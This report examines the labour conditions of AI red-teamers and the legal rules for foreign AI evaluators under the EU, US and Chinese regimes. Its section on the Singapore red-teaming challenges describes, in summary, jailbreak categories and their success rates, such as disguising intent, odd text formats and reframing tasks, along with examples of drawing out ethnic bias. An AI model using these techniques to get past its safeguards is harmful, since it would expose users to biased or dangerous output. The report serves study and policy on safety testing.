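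Workers also face irregular work, which a minimum hourly rate does not address. An investigation for the Pulitzer Center analysed thousands of job postings from Mindrift, a platform in the Netherlands-based Nebius Group, and concluded that it recruits large numbers of AI trainers despite having limited work for them. The apparent size of the workforce helps to win contracts. In Kenya, outsourcing firms place workers "on the bench", which AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* describes as unpaid suspension while on call. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* reports that more than 1,000 Kenyan workers lost their jobs when Meta ended its contract with Sama. Workers on a red-teaming project that ends when a model is released would face the same risk.

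### What local testers find

The best public evidence for using local testers comes from Singapore. In November 2024 its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and the American non-profit Humane Intelligence brought together 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology from nine Asian countries. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), each country's experts first listed the stereotypes that mattered most in their country. The Indian experts added caste to the common categories, and the South Korean experts added physical appearance. The experts then tested codenamed models from Anthropic, Meta, Cohere and AI Singapore, in English and in a regional language. They had to avoid hacking techniques and write requests that an ordinary user might make.

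One Singaporean tester asked a model for a conversation among three prisoners (a gambler, a drunk and a drug user) with "relevant names". The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name. A reviewer in California might see nothing wrong with that answer. Kim and colleagues found something similar in South Korea, where participants who had all faced prejudice against graduates of universities outside Seoul used that experience to work out how to draw the same prejudice out of a model.

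In the Singapore challenge, testers flagged 829 English answers as biased, and annotators upheld 408 of them, or 49.2%. In regional languages, annotators upheld 927 of 1,380, or 67.2%. These percentages measure how often annotators agreed with testers, not how often the models failed. IMDA takes the gap as an indication that safeguards hold up less well outside English. It may well be right, but IMDA's own staff marked the English answers, while an appointed annotator for each country marked the regional ones, so stricter marking in English could produce the same gap. IMDA calls the findings indicative and says annotation was the hardest part of the project.

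The second challenge, in January 2026, largely solved the annotation problem by using a capture-the-flag format, so no annotator had to judge the answers. More than 80 testers from 14 countries attacked the same seven simulated applications in English and in a regional language. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) gives the share of attempts that succeeded:

| Type of attack | English | Regional languages |
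|---|---|---|
| Phrasing that hides the request's intent | 48.15% | 58.90% |
| Unusual characters or text formats | 21.59% | 52.54% |
| Appeals to authority or social custom | 37.56% | 26.26% |
| Presenting the request as another task | 46.28% | 47.25% |

The regional rate is far higher for one type of attack, about a point higher for another, and lower for appeals to authority and custom, where one might have expected local knowledge to help most. The comparison is also imperfect because testers could reuse in one language what they had learned in the other, and because the regional versions began as machine translations, which partner institutes then checked. Both underlying models, at 27 billion parameters, were much smaller than the leading commercial models, which may do better. "Safety is worse outside English" is a fair summary of the two challenges, but the size of the difference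 is still very uncertain.

In the 2026 report, Vietnamese testers finished their easy challenges within 30 minutes, then tried the same strategy on applications in other regional languages, such as Malay, with much less success. If each language has its own weak points, a developer cannot buy a single "non-English" test from the cheapest supplier and assume that it covers them all. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes one participant who needed 58 techniques and more than an hour to extract data in English, but only one simple question in Khmer.

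Testers need some knowledge of local law as well as the local language. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) reports on tests of a Thai bank's internal chatbot, meant to explain staff benefits. When testers asked in Thai about the stock market, it named particular securities in a way that could be taken as investment advice. A tester needs some idea of Thai financial rules to recognize why this is a problem for the bank.

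Testing for compliance with local law can also mean testing for censorship. One expert whom Ren and colleagues interviewed had tested whether a Chinese government chatbot would repeat terms from a list of four to five thousand sensitive ones, which government agencies and monitoring firms had compiled. A foreign developer that buys such a test gets real local expertise, though many people would not describe the result as safety.

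A handful of experts does not represent a country either. The University of Tokyo (2024) lists six participants from Japan in the first challenge, all from universities or AI organisations. They could judge Japanese far better than a team in San Francisco could, but they might still miss what a factory worker or a teenager would notice.

### Harm to workers and attempts to reduce it

The same closeness that makes local testers useful can make the work more painful. Kim and colleagues found that participants felt stress and had negative thoughts about their own group after drawing out insults against it. Participants also felt a greater sense of agency, because they saw themselves as protecting others. The researchers took precautions that a commercial platform might skip. They disclosed the risk in the recruitment notice, screened applicants for symptoms of trauma, and gave information about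 counselling to the seven they turned away. The results therefore probably understate the harm to testers who aren't screened.

Most companies in Ren and colleagues' study offered no formal psychological support. One interviewee said managers had gradually moved women into testing for pornographic output after male colleagues left or complained. *Worker Discretion Advised* says that crowdworkers often do such tasks alone, without the training or support that some direct employees receive.

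Warnings are the cheapest remedy, and *Worker Discretion Advised* examines how to design better ones. They help only if they reach the worker and the worker can afford to refuse the task. Counselling is harder to arrange across a border, and *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* says that consistent support can become infeasible when red-teamers work across organisations and countries. It describes a community of people in similar roles as among the most effective protections, but the industry keeps workers apart and binds them to secrecy.

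Outside pressure has had mixed results. Fairwork (2025), an Oxford-based project, assesses companies such as Sama on five dimensions, including pay, conditions and contracts. Buyers are free to ignore its scores, and Fairwork argues that without binding rules the market favours speed, scale and low cost. Kenya's Data Labelers' Association wants a code of conduct that includes equitable pay. In Dublin, workers at Covalen, which provides AI training and other services to Meta, went on strike in January 2026. None of this yet shows that red-teamers' conditions have improved. Developers' wage floors would be the easiest remedy to check if developers published audited payroll data from their suppliers.

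### Paying for each failure

Piece rates harm the client as well as the worker, because any flat rate per failure pushes testers towards what they already know will work. In a hypothetical example, a platform pays $1 for each failure it accepts. A tester who submits 20 easy attempts an hour, with 60% accepted, earns $12 an hour. A tester who spends two hours looking for a subtle failure, with a one-in-ten chance of success, earns an average of five cents an hour. The platform would have to pay $240 for the subtle failure to make average earnings equal.

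Singapore's first challenge shows how scoring can affect the main result. Testers earned three points for a success with one prompt, but only one point for a success with three. IMDA chose this scale because short exchanges are easier to turn into automated tests. It then found that 86.1% of successful attempts used only one prompt, and concluded that bias is not difficult to elicit. That may be true, but the scoring also gave testers a strong incentive to stop at one prompt.

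IMDA tried to offset the incentive to look for easy failures by giving bonus points for covering several kinds of bias and for unique approaches. Gray Swan set 44 target behaviours and released them in four waves, which at least stops contestants from choosing only the easiest targets. Neither organiser ran a comparison group under different rules, so there is no good evidence on how well these fixes work. Hourly pay would remove the incentive, but the buyer would have to trust that testers were trying.

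### How much automation has replaced

Of the 228 red-teaming exercises and methods that Feffer and colleagues reviewed in the research literature, 190 were automated. Papers are a poor guide to how many people do this work, however, because researchers write about new methods and contractors have little reason to publish. In a study published in 2025, Ren and colleagues found that 11 of 15 red-teamers had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available. The tools have probably improved a good deal since.

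By late 2026, models probably write most of the attacks in some areas while people still decide what to look for and judge the difficult answers. *SURE* used language models to generate part of its dataset, partly to spare workers from harmful content. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025) turned local knowledge into a test in Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil that anyone can rerun without hiring a new team. After its first challenge, IMDA said it was exploring automation because human testing takes so many resources, but it still flew in more than 80 people for the second.

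Judging is the harder part to automate. In the first challenge, Thai testers gave a model a false, insulting explanation of an idiom for someone clever and experienced, and the model repeated the insult. A similar model acting as judge might well have approved the answer. If this pattern holds, automation will mostly replace the work that developers send abroad to save money, leaving work that requires local knowledge. The remaining testers should then have more bargaining power, although *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* warns that automation may instead make them less visible and divert money from supporting them.

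## Licensing, establishment and local-content rules for evaluators

Contract red-teamers need no licence, which helps explain why their work moves abroad so easily. But when a law requires developers to use an outside evaluator, legislators have to decide who qualifies. As of early December 2026, few AI laws excluded foreign evaluators outright. Much of this openness exists only because legislators did not address foreign evaluators, and later regulations could narrow it.

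### Six kinds of exclusion

Some rules exclude foreign evaluators on purpose. Others do so as a side effect of another aim, such as having someone local to sue.

| Rule | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Local incorporation | The ability of regulators and clients to inspect, fine or sue the evaluator | Fixed legal and office costs, and therefore fewer evaluators |
| A licence or register | Minimum quality, or at least a public record of who does the work | Little for a simple register, but a lot if a licence demands local qualifications |
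| Nationality or security clearance | Classified knowledge | Skilled foreigners, and months of delay while officials vet staff |
| Residence of key staff | Access to the person who signed the report | A local signatory who may not have done the testing |
| Data kept in the country | Personal data and dangerous findings, by keeping them away from foreign courts and police | Duplicate computing or extra travel, and less pooling of results between countries |
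| Limits on who may bid for public contracts | Local industry and skills | Fewer bids and probably higher prices |

Local incorporation is expensive for AI auditors mainly because few developers need an audit. Suppose D developers each buy one audit a year, an auditor earns a margin m on each after paying for the work itself, and a local company costs K a year to run. The market can then support at most D × m / K auditors of equal size. With ten developers, a margin of $150,000 and a local company costing $400,000 (all assumptions), the limit is 3.75, so the market can support three auditors. If the law required only registration, at a total cost of $20,000 a year, the limit would be 75, and a shortage of skilled people would restrict the number of auditors long before it reached that level.

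The case for licences is more mixed. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from inside the audit industry, argues that a credible market stops careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. As in financial auditing, though, a licence can also shut out competent newcomers, and existing auditors usually have considerable influence over its terms.

A foreign firm could provide some of these protections more cheaply, without moving any staff, by posting a bond against fines and appointing a local agent to receive legal papers. Clearance is harder to replace, because a government vets people by checking their past, and it needs another government's help to check a past abroad.

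### What the main laws require

The table shows the rules as of early December 2026. "No test" means the text has no condition about nationality, residence or place of incorporation.

| Rule | Is outside assessment compulsory? | Can a foreign evaluator qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, notified bodies | For some high-risk systems | Only through a company in a member state, unless a recognition agreement applies |
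| EU AI Act, Article 92 | When the Commission decides to evaluate a model | Yes, if the Commission appoints it; no test in the Act |
| EU Code of Practice | For signatories, with exceptions | Yes; no test |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Yes; no test |
| California AB 1405 | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | Yes, after registering; no test |
| California SB 813 | No | The text is silent, and the state has yet to write the criteria |
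| New York RAISE Act | No | The question does not arise |
| White House Accord | By voluntary promise | The text is silent |
| China, generative AI assessments | Yes, for many public services | The text is silent, and providers may assess themselves |

### European high-risk systems

The AI Act's strictest product rules cover high-risk systems, including software that ranks job applicants or identifies people from their faces. For most of the listed uses, including hiring, the provider (the company that develops a system and puts it on the market) checks its own system and signs a declaration. It can hire a tester from any country to help. The Act requires an outside assessment mainly for some biometric systems whose providers have not fully applied harmonised European standards, and for AI in products such as medical devices that already need outside certification under other EU laws.

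This outside assessor must normally be a notified body, an organisation that a member state has approved for the task and reported to the Commission. A notified body must be established under the national law of a member state, according to the European Commission's *Article 31*. It must also have legal personality and be independent of the provider, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 31 Requirements Relating to Notified Bodies*. These rules do not restrict foreign ownership or the nationality of staff, so a British or American group can own a notified body.

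A company without a European entity cannot apply for notification as a conformity assessment body under the EU AI Act. Each applicant must go to the authority in the member state where it is established, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 29 Application of a conformity assessment body for notification*, and a company established only in London has no such authority. The rules are easier for foreign developers. Article 2, in the Emerging Technology Observatory's copy, refers to authorised representatives of providers from outside the Union, so a Californian developer can sell in Europe through a local agent. The Act has no equivalent for evaluators, although Article 39 leaves room for bodies in countries that have a recognition agreement with the EU.

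Article 33 allows a notified body to subcontract specific tasks if the provider agrees. The notified body stays fully responsible, must inform its national authority, and must ensure that the subcontractor meets the requirements of Article 31. Read literally, those requirements include being established under the law of a member state, which would stop a London laboratory from doing any of the work. The EU's 2008 template for product laws offers decent support for a looser reading. It also holds subcontractors to the standards for notified bodies, yet it makes the notified body responsible for them "wherever these are established", which suggests that its drafters expected some to be outside the EU. The phrase could also mean anywhere within the EU, so a notified body would be wise to ask its national authority before hiring a British subcontractor.

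### European rules for general-purpose models

The most powerful general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, fall under a separate part of the Act that is much more open to foreign evaluators. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model when the developer's documents are insufficient, or to investigate a risk that could affect the whole Union. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. They must have expertise in AI, be independent of any AI provider, and be able to work carefully and objectively, but the Act does not require them to be European. The Commission can request access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means, and can fine a developer that refuses. A foreign expert it appoints would therefore have legal backing for access, which AISI lacks when it tests under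 a voluntary agreement.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter commits signatories to testing their riskiest models themselves and also having independent external evaluators test them. These evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, experience of testing models, and adequate information security, but the Code has no rule about where they come from.

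Europe's requirement for outside evaluation has two exceptions. A developer can skip the evaluation if its model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already been through the process, or if it has made its best efforts to find a qualified evaluator and failed. The second exception gives Europe a reason to keep accepting evaluators from outside Europe. If only European evaluators counted, developers could more often truthfully say that they couldn't find a qualified one.

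European rules allow foreign evaluators to examine models that might help someone build a weapon, but bar them from certifying some facial-recognition systems. The difference is mostly historical. The rules for high-risk systems follow older product law, under which national authorities approve and supervise the certifiers of lifts and medical devices. The rules for general-purpose models had no such precedent, and few evaluators were available in any country.

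The AI Office also buys technical help. In 2025 it opened a tender worth about €9 million, in six lots. Four covered loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Another covered wider social risks, and the last was for software to test AI agents.

For contracts of this kind, EU rules allow bids from member states and from countries with a procurement agreement that covers the purchase. The United Kingdom belongs to the World Trade Organization's Government Procurement Agreement, whose members open listed purchases to each other's companies. The EU's list includes computer services and technical testing but excludes research and development. Designing a new test could reasonably count as either testing or research, so a British firm's right to bid could therefore depend on how the work is classified. EU spending programmes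 can also restrict foreign participation on security grounds, so bidders have to check the terms of each tender.

### Illinois

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. Its law, SB 315, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Each must hire a third party to audit it every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls and check whether it has written, published and followed a framework for managing catastrophic risks, but does not have to test the model.

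The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety. The auditor and the company it audits may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The Act does not require an Illinois office, American staff or a professional licence, so a foreign firm can qualify.

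Three other features could still favour American firms. One is that auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" is the name of a specific set of rules for auditing financial statements. Those rules fit an AI safety framework poorly, so a looser reading seems more likely, but an accountancy firm could argue that the work belongs to its profession.

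Another is the developer's power to protect secrets. The auditor has a right to all the materials it reasonably needs, but the developer can require it to read them on site, restrict note-taking and impose other security measures, including to protect US national security. On-site reading means that a foreign firm's staff must travel and get visas. A developer might even cite national security to keep foreign staff away from some documents. The Act does not settle whether this would be a legitimate protocol or a denial of necessary access.

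The third comes from the penalties. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, report that a developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for an initial violation, including failure to have the required audit, and up to $3 million for each later one. Illinois does not approve auditors in advance, so if the state's attorney general later decided that an auditor lacked competence, the developer could be penalised. A cautious legal department will therefore probably prefer an auditor whose name a court would recognise, even if a small foreign laboratory knows far more about AI. But the Act expressly accepts experience of contracting with experts, so an American accountancy firm could sign the report while a London laboratory did the technical work.

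Foreign firms still have time to build a track record. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start gives evaluators roughly a year and a half to develop the expertise the law will require. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers might run a trial audit first, which would let a foreign firm demonstrate its work before penalties apply. They also note that Illinois passed the law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers, so a firm that invests heavily in Illinois audits takes some political risk.

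### California and New York

California's AB 1405 regulates AI auditors but does not require anyone to hire them. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without joining a state register. A covered audit assesses the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. Auditors register by providing contact details, a list of the California laws under which they work, any certifications, a description of up to 500 words and a standard operating procedure. The fee cannot exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme. AB 1405 has no nationality or residence test, so a foreign firm can register from abroad.

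Under AB 1405, registered auditors must keep their records for ten years, stay independent of the client and avoid auditing their own work. They cannot assign someone who held a relevant job at the client in the previous 12 months. Accountants with a California licence or permission to practise there count as meeting the requirements on independence and report contents if they follow their own profession's rules. A British chartered accountant without that status would have to meet those requirements directly. This is a small disadvantage, mostly in paperwork, but clients might see the special treatment of California-authorised accountants as a sign of official trust.

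SB 813 creates a more prestigious status, the "independent verification organization", for auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements and designation criteria. The agency must consider expertise, conflicts of interest and independence, and must set up suspension procedures that take cybersecurity lapses into account. The law does not require an organisation to be Californian or American, but it does not forbid the agency from adding such a condition. Foreign evaluators therefore have good reason to join the working groups that will advise on the criteria.

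Nobody has to hire one of these organisations, and the California State Senate describes the framework as voluntary. Designation could still be valuable because, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can treat an audit under an identified standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence. In a comment published by MLex (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, calls the two laws a first step towards future audit requirements. If she is right, organisations could later need to be on the register, which is now easy to join, to do compulsory audits.

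New York's RAISE Act covers many of the same developers, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither New York nor California requires independent audits. A developer in New York can choose to hire a foreign evaluator, and no auditor needs to qualify under the Act.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside assessment, and oversight by a board committee. The text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) refers to "an independent external auditor or evaluator" and sets no nationality or qualification requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord*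 notes that the Accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method.

Each company can therefore choose a foreign auditor. It could also choose a weak one, and the Accord provides no legal way to object. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the Accord as a voluntary, single-page document. Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

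The most recent step could in practice restrict which evaluators the companies can choose. Officials met the companies on 3 December, and Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) quotes a White House statement that they had agreed to adopt minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also promised to hire an external auditor by the end of December, a month before those standards are due. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, so its summary deserves some caution, although it quotes the statement directly. The auditor deadline leaves very little time to vet a new evaluator and negotiate access, which favours evaluators that already work with a developer. Some of these are foreign or part of foreign groups, such as Apollo Research at OpenAI and Accenture at Anthropic.

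### China

Measures that China issued in 2023 require providers of public generative AI services to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms if the services could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Rules from 2018 let a provider do the assessment itself or commission a third party, and do not specify where the third party must come from. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 adds details, such as a bank of at least 2,000 test questions.

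In theory, then, a foreign company could assess a Chinese chatbot, but it would have little prospect of doing so. Much of the test concerns politically sensitive content, and the provider has to submit the results to the authorities, who can run their own tests. Because the regulator does not need a foreign evaluator's opinion, a Chinese provider has few reasons to pay for one.

China's rules for testing the security of important computer systems are far more explicit. Measures from 2007 sort systems into five levels by the damage that a failure could cause. For a system at the third level or above, the tester must be a company or institution registered in mainland China, with Chinese investors and only Chinese citizens on its staff. The tests cover the security of computer systems, including those that host AI services, but not how a model behaves. Still, the rules show that a government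 can close this market completely to foreign groups by combining requirements on incorporation, ownership and nationality. A foreign group could meet any one of these requirements, for example by opening a local company, but not all three.

### A London firm with two jobs

A Californian developer might ask a London company with 30 staff and no offices abroad to carry out the Illinois audit, and a European client might ask the same company to test a high-risk system for sale in the EU.

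For the Illinois audit in 2028, the firm needs no American state's permission to audit. It first has to check that it has no financial interest in the developer. The Act does not define "financial interest", so a partner who owns shares in the developer should probably sell them or stay off the job. The firm then gives the developer evidence of its competence, in case the attorney general asks for it. If the developer insists that auditors read documents on its premises, the firm's staff have to travel to San Francisco, and a business-visitor visa may not cover months of work there. Export controls could also limit what British staff may see. The lead auditor signs the report in their own name, without an American licence.

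The 2029 audit may require the London firm to register in California. AB 1405 covers audits of controls needed to comply with "state law", which it does not define. The phrase most likely means California law, because registrants have to list the California laws under which they work. On that reading, an audit that covers only Illinois duties would fall outside AB 1405. But California also requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and the developer will probably use one document for both states. If the client asks the firm to add even a paragraph on compliance in California, the firm probably has to register. Registration is cheap enough that the firm should do it even if it is not required to.

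The London firm's role in the European job depends on what the system does. If the system ranks job applicants, the firm can test it from London and give the results to the provider, which signs the declaration. If it identifies people from their faces and the provider has not fully applied harmonised standards, a notified body must do the assessment, and the London firm cannot be that body.

The evaluator could still test the system as a contractor for the provider or a subcontractor for the notified body, but in either case the notified body would decide whether the system passes. Working for the provider, which could pass the results to the notified body, is the cheapest option, but the notified body may want to repeat the tests. Subcontracting is possible only if the provider agrees and the national authority accepts the looser reading of Article 33.

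To make that decision itself, the firm would need a European company. British notified bodies lost their EU status when the UK left the single market at the end of 2020, and BSI, a large British certification company, has continued to certify medical devices for Europe through a Dutch subsidiary. A 30-person firm would find setting up such a subsidiary much harder. Article 31 requires a notified body to have enough in-house expertise to judge work it subcontracts, so a Dublin office with one lawyer would not be enough. If the subsidiary cost $400,000 a year, as in the earlier example, and earned an assumed margin of $100,000 on each assessment, it would need four assessments a year to break even. It also could not sell consultancy that compromised its independence, so the group might lose some existing clients.

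## Recognition and supervision of foreign auditors

A Dublin subsidiary would help the London firm get its results accepted in Europe, but it would not improve the firm's tests. Governments can spare foreign evaluators the expense of a local subsidiary by accepting foreign results on their own initiative, signing a mutual recognition agreement, or relying on accreditation. Accreditation is a formal finding by an authorised body that an evaluator is competent to do specified tests or audits.

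### Unilateral acceptance and mutual recognition

Unilateral acceptance is the quickest route because it requires no negotiation. Britain still admits many products on the strength of the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product meets its rules, although the EU no longer accepts British certifiers. This saves British importers money, but Britain gave up something it could have bargained with. The Illinois audit law and the EU's Code of Practice are open to evaluators from any country, but the Illinois attorney general or the Commission's AI Office could still decide that a particular evaluation was inadequate.

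Under a mutual recognition agreement, each government designates laboratories or certifiers that it considers competent, and the other government accepts their results. Most such agreements don't change either side's rules. A London laboratory, for example, would test a product for the French market against EU rules. A manufacturer selling in both markets could therefore use one laboratory but would still have to meet both sets of requirements. Under agreements on professional licences, governments instead recognise a person's qualifications and then accept what that person signs.

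A government may want to recognise only the measurements behind a foreign AI certificate, and not the verdict on safety. For example, it could accept AISI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy range and still decide for itself whether the model is safe to sell. Trust in the laboratory is enough to accept a measurement, but accepting a verdict also requires agreement about how much risk is tolerable, which governments are much less likely to reach.

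Trade agreements do not yet require countries to recognise each other's AI audits. da Fonseca Azevedo (2024), in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, counts five agreements with provisions specifically on AI, most of which aim to encourage cooperation. The most comprehensive, between the United Kingdom and Singapore, covers technical standards and opportunities for joint testing, but joint testing does not oblige either country to accept the other's certificates. Meltzer (2023), in *Toward international cooperation on foundational AI models*, proposes that governments develop recognition agreements for AI audits and commit to basing their own rules on international standards. The standards probably have to come first, because two governments can hardly judge whether their auditors are equivalent without knowing which standards the auditors apply.

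### Accreditation

A national accreditation body sends assessors to a laboratory to compare its staff, methods and records with an international standard. Accreditation bodies from other countries evaluate the national body, and bodies that pass these evaluations agree to treat one another's accreditations as equivalent.

Until the end of 2025, two organisations ran the international recognition arrangements. According to IAAC, the regional association for the Americas, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) covered testing, calibration and inspection, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) covered certification. On 1 January 2026 a single body, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, began full operations with its own recognition arrangement (IAF, 2026). The new arrangement covers all areas of conformity assessment, which means checking that something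 meets specified requirements. According to ENAC, Spain's accreditation body, the new organisation's first members include 156 accreditation bodies, along with other stakeholders. Recognition negotiated in pairs among those 156 would require 12,090 separate agreements (156 × 155 / 2). SAC, Singapore's accreditation body, has confirmed that accreditations it issued under the ILAC and IAF arrangements remain valid during the transition.

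The arrangement commits accreditation bodies but not governments. Kuch and Kirmes write in *AI Certification* that accreditation ensures that members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) can recognise a foreign body's results as equivalent to those of their own bodies. That fairly describes the system's purpose, but a regulator can still refuse to recognise those results. Accreditation alone would not make the London firm an EU notified body.

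Three standards matter most for AI.

| Standard | Who must meet it | Example in AI | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | A laboratory that measures how often a model completes a cyberattack | Which test to use and what score is acceptable |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products, processes and services | A body that certifies a facial-recognition system | The detailed certification scheme for that kind of system |
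| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify AI management systems | A body that audits how a developer assigns responsibility and monitors its systems | How any particular model behaves |

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, supports certification against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for the policies and procedures through which a company manages AI. Anthropic announced a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 in January 2025. Such a certificate can gain acceptance abroad because auditors in many countries know how to examine a management system. It shows a foreign regulator that the company has procedures and follows them, but provides very little information about whether the company's newest model would help someone build a weapon.

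Kuch and Kirmes argue that the procedures for certifying AI are largely in place but the technical content is missing. There is no agreed measure of bias in a dataset, for instance, or agreed threshold above which a model counts as robust. They conclude that certifiers have to assess complex models indirectly, through management systems and monitoring. Their admission that these measures are missing is more persuasive because both work for Germany's accreditation body and might be expected to think well of accreditation. The measures are missing even though many AI standards exist. Da Fonseca Azevedo reports that by 2024 the International Telecommunication Union had published more than 100 standards on AI, and the main ISO/IEC committee had published 31.

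Under ISO/IEC 17025, laboratories can use their own methods instead of waiting for a standard test, provided they validate them by showing that the methods measure what they claim to measure. Validation might have caught the router fault in Zero Energy. Accreditation bodies can also grant a flexible scope, which lets a laboratory add or change methods within a defined field without a new assessment each time. This would suit AI testing much better than accreditation for one named test, which models might solve before accreditation was complete.

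Accredited laboratories also compare results with one another, and this is harder for AI than for, say, water samples, because a model can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Suppose a second laboratory ran GPT-6.2 Astra on a copy of Zero Energy and recorded nine successes in 12 runs, against AISI's 12 in 12. If the two set-ups were really identical, the chance that all three failures would fall in the same laboratory is

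2 × C(12,3) / C(24,3) = 2 × 220 / 2,024 ≈ 22%,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Nobody could safely conclude from this that either laboratory had made a mistake. If the same gap persisted over 120 runs each, chance would be a hopeless explanation, and at the median price of $168 a run the exercise would cost each laboratory about $20,000.

### Article 39 of the AI Act

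Under Article 39 of the EU AI Act, a body established in a country that has concluded an agreement with the EU may do the work of a notified body, which includes certifying high-risk systems, if it meets the requirements of Article 31 or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. Foreign bodies have to rely on equivalence because Article 31 requires a notified body to be established under the law of a member state.

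The European Commission's *Recital 127* explains the reasoning behind the article. It links the recognition of foreign results to the EU's WTO commitments and calls on the Commission to "actively explore" suitable international instruments, in particular mutual recognition agreements. A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty by itself, so a British certifier could not sue the Commission for failing to negotiate.

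As of early December 2026, no recognition agreement appears to cover assessments under the AI Act. The EU's older agreements with the United States, Japan, Switzerland and others apply only to listed groups of products, such as radio equipment. Such agreements can lose their effect if they aren't updated when the rules change, and an AI agreement would need updating far more often. When new EU rules on medical devices took effect in May 2021, the EU declined to update the medical devices chapter of the Swiss agreement during a wider dispute with Switzerland, and Swiss manufacturers immediately lost their easy access to the EU market.

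Governments also face little pressure to negotiate a new agreement, because most providers of high-risk systems can assess their own systems. For products that need outside certification, such as medical devices, governments could add AI requirements to an existing agreement. Article 39 makes no difference to evaluators of general-purpose models, who can already come from any country.

### AI testing under the services treaty

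Without a recognition agreement, a foreign evaluator might turn to the General Agreement on Trade in Services. Each WTO member lists the services it has opened, separately for each mode of supply, along with any limits it wants to keep. An evaluator's legal position therefore depends first on which service it supplies, and most members used a classification of services from 1991.

Three of the categories could fit. Computer services include consultancy on software and its development and implementation. Technical testing covers the composition and physical properties of materials and the performance of mechanical and electrical systems, with a residual class for other tests. Accounting and auditing covers examining accounting records to give an opinion on financial statements.

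An evaluation or a red-teaming exercise is therefore most likely a computer service or technical testing. Computer services seems the better category when the evaluator builds software and runs it against other software, and technical testing seems better when the client mainly buys a measured result. An audit of a developer's safety practices is probably not "auditing" in the treaty's sense, because it does not involve examining financial statements. Management consulting would be closer. These classifications would help foreign AI auditors, since members have generally opened computer services and consulting further than accountancy. A country that wanted to protect its accountants could reply that its law, like the one in Illinois, borrows terms from accountancy.

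The WTO's highest tribunal, the Appellate Body, has twice held members to old commitments in ways they had not expected. In 2005, in a case brought by Antigua and Barbuda, it rejected the United States' argument that its commitment to open "other recreational services" did not include gambling. In 2009 it held that China's commitment on the distribution of sound recordings covered music sold online, because the words were generic enough for their meaning to change over time. The same reasoning would make it hard for a member to argue that its commitment on computer services excludes AI on the grounds that language models were not being tested in 1991.

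The table applies the treaty to a hypothetical country that has opened the relevant service in every mode without listing any limits.

| Rule the country adopts | Main articles | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| No more than three evaluators may operate | XVI, market access | Breach, even if all three places are open to foreigners |
| Only locally incorporated firms may sign a report | XVI and XVII, national treatment | Breach for remote supply |
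| Only citizens may test models | XVII | Breach, unless an exception applies |
| Every evaluator must pass the same competence test | VI, domestic regulation | Lawful if the country runs the test objectively and impartially |
| British licences count but Israeli ones do not | II, equal treatment of foreign countries, and VII, recognition | Lawful if Israel gets a fair chance to show that its licences are equivalent |
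| A ministry hires only domestic testers for its own use | XIII, government procurement | Outside these rules, though a separate procurement agreement may apply |

The conclusion about local incorporation relies on the gambling case, in which the Appellate Body treated a ban on remote supply as a quota of zero. Article VI also requires members to have procedures for checking the competence of foreign professionals, but only in professional services they have opened to foreign suppliers. Accountancy is classed as a professional service, but computer services are not. A foreign AI auditor would therefore face more restrictions if the law treated it as an accountant rather than a computer services supplier, but it would also have a stronger right to prove its competence.

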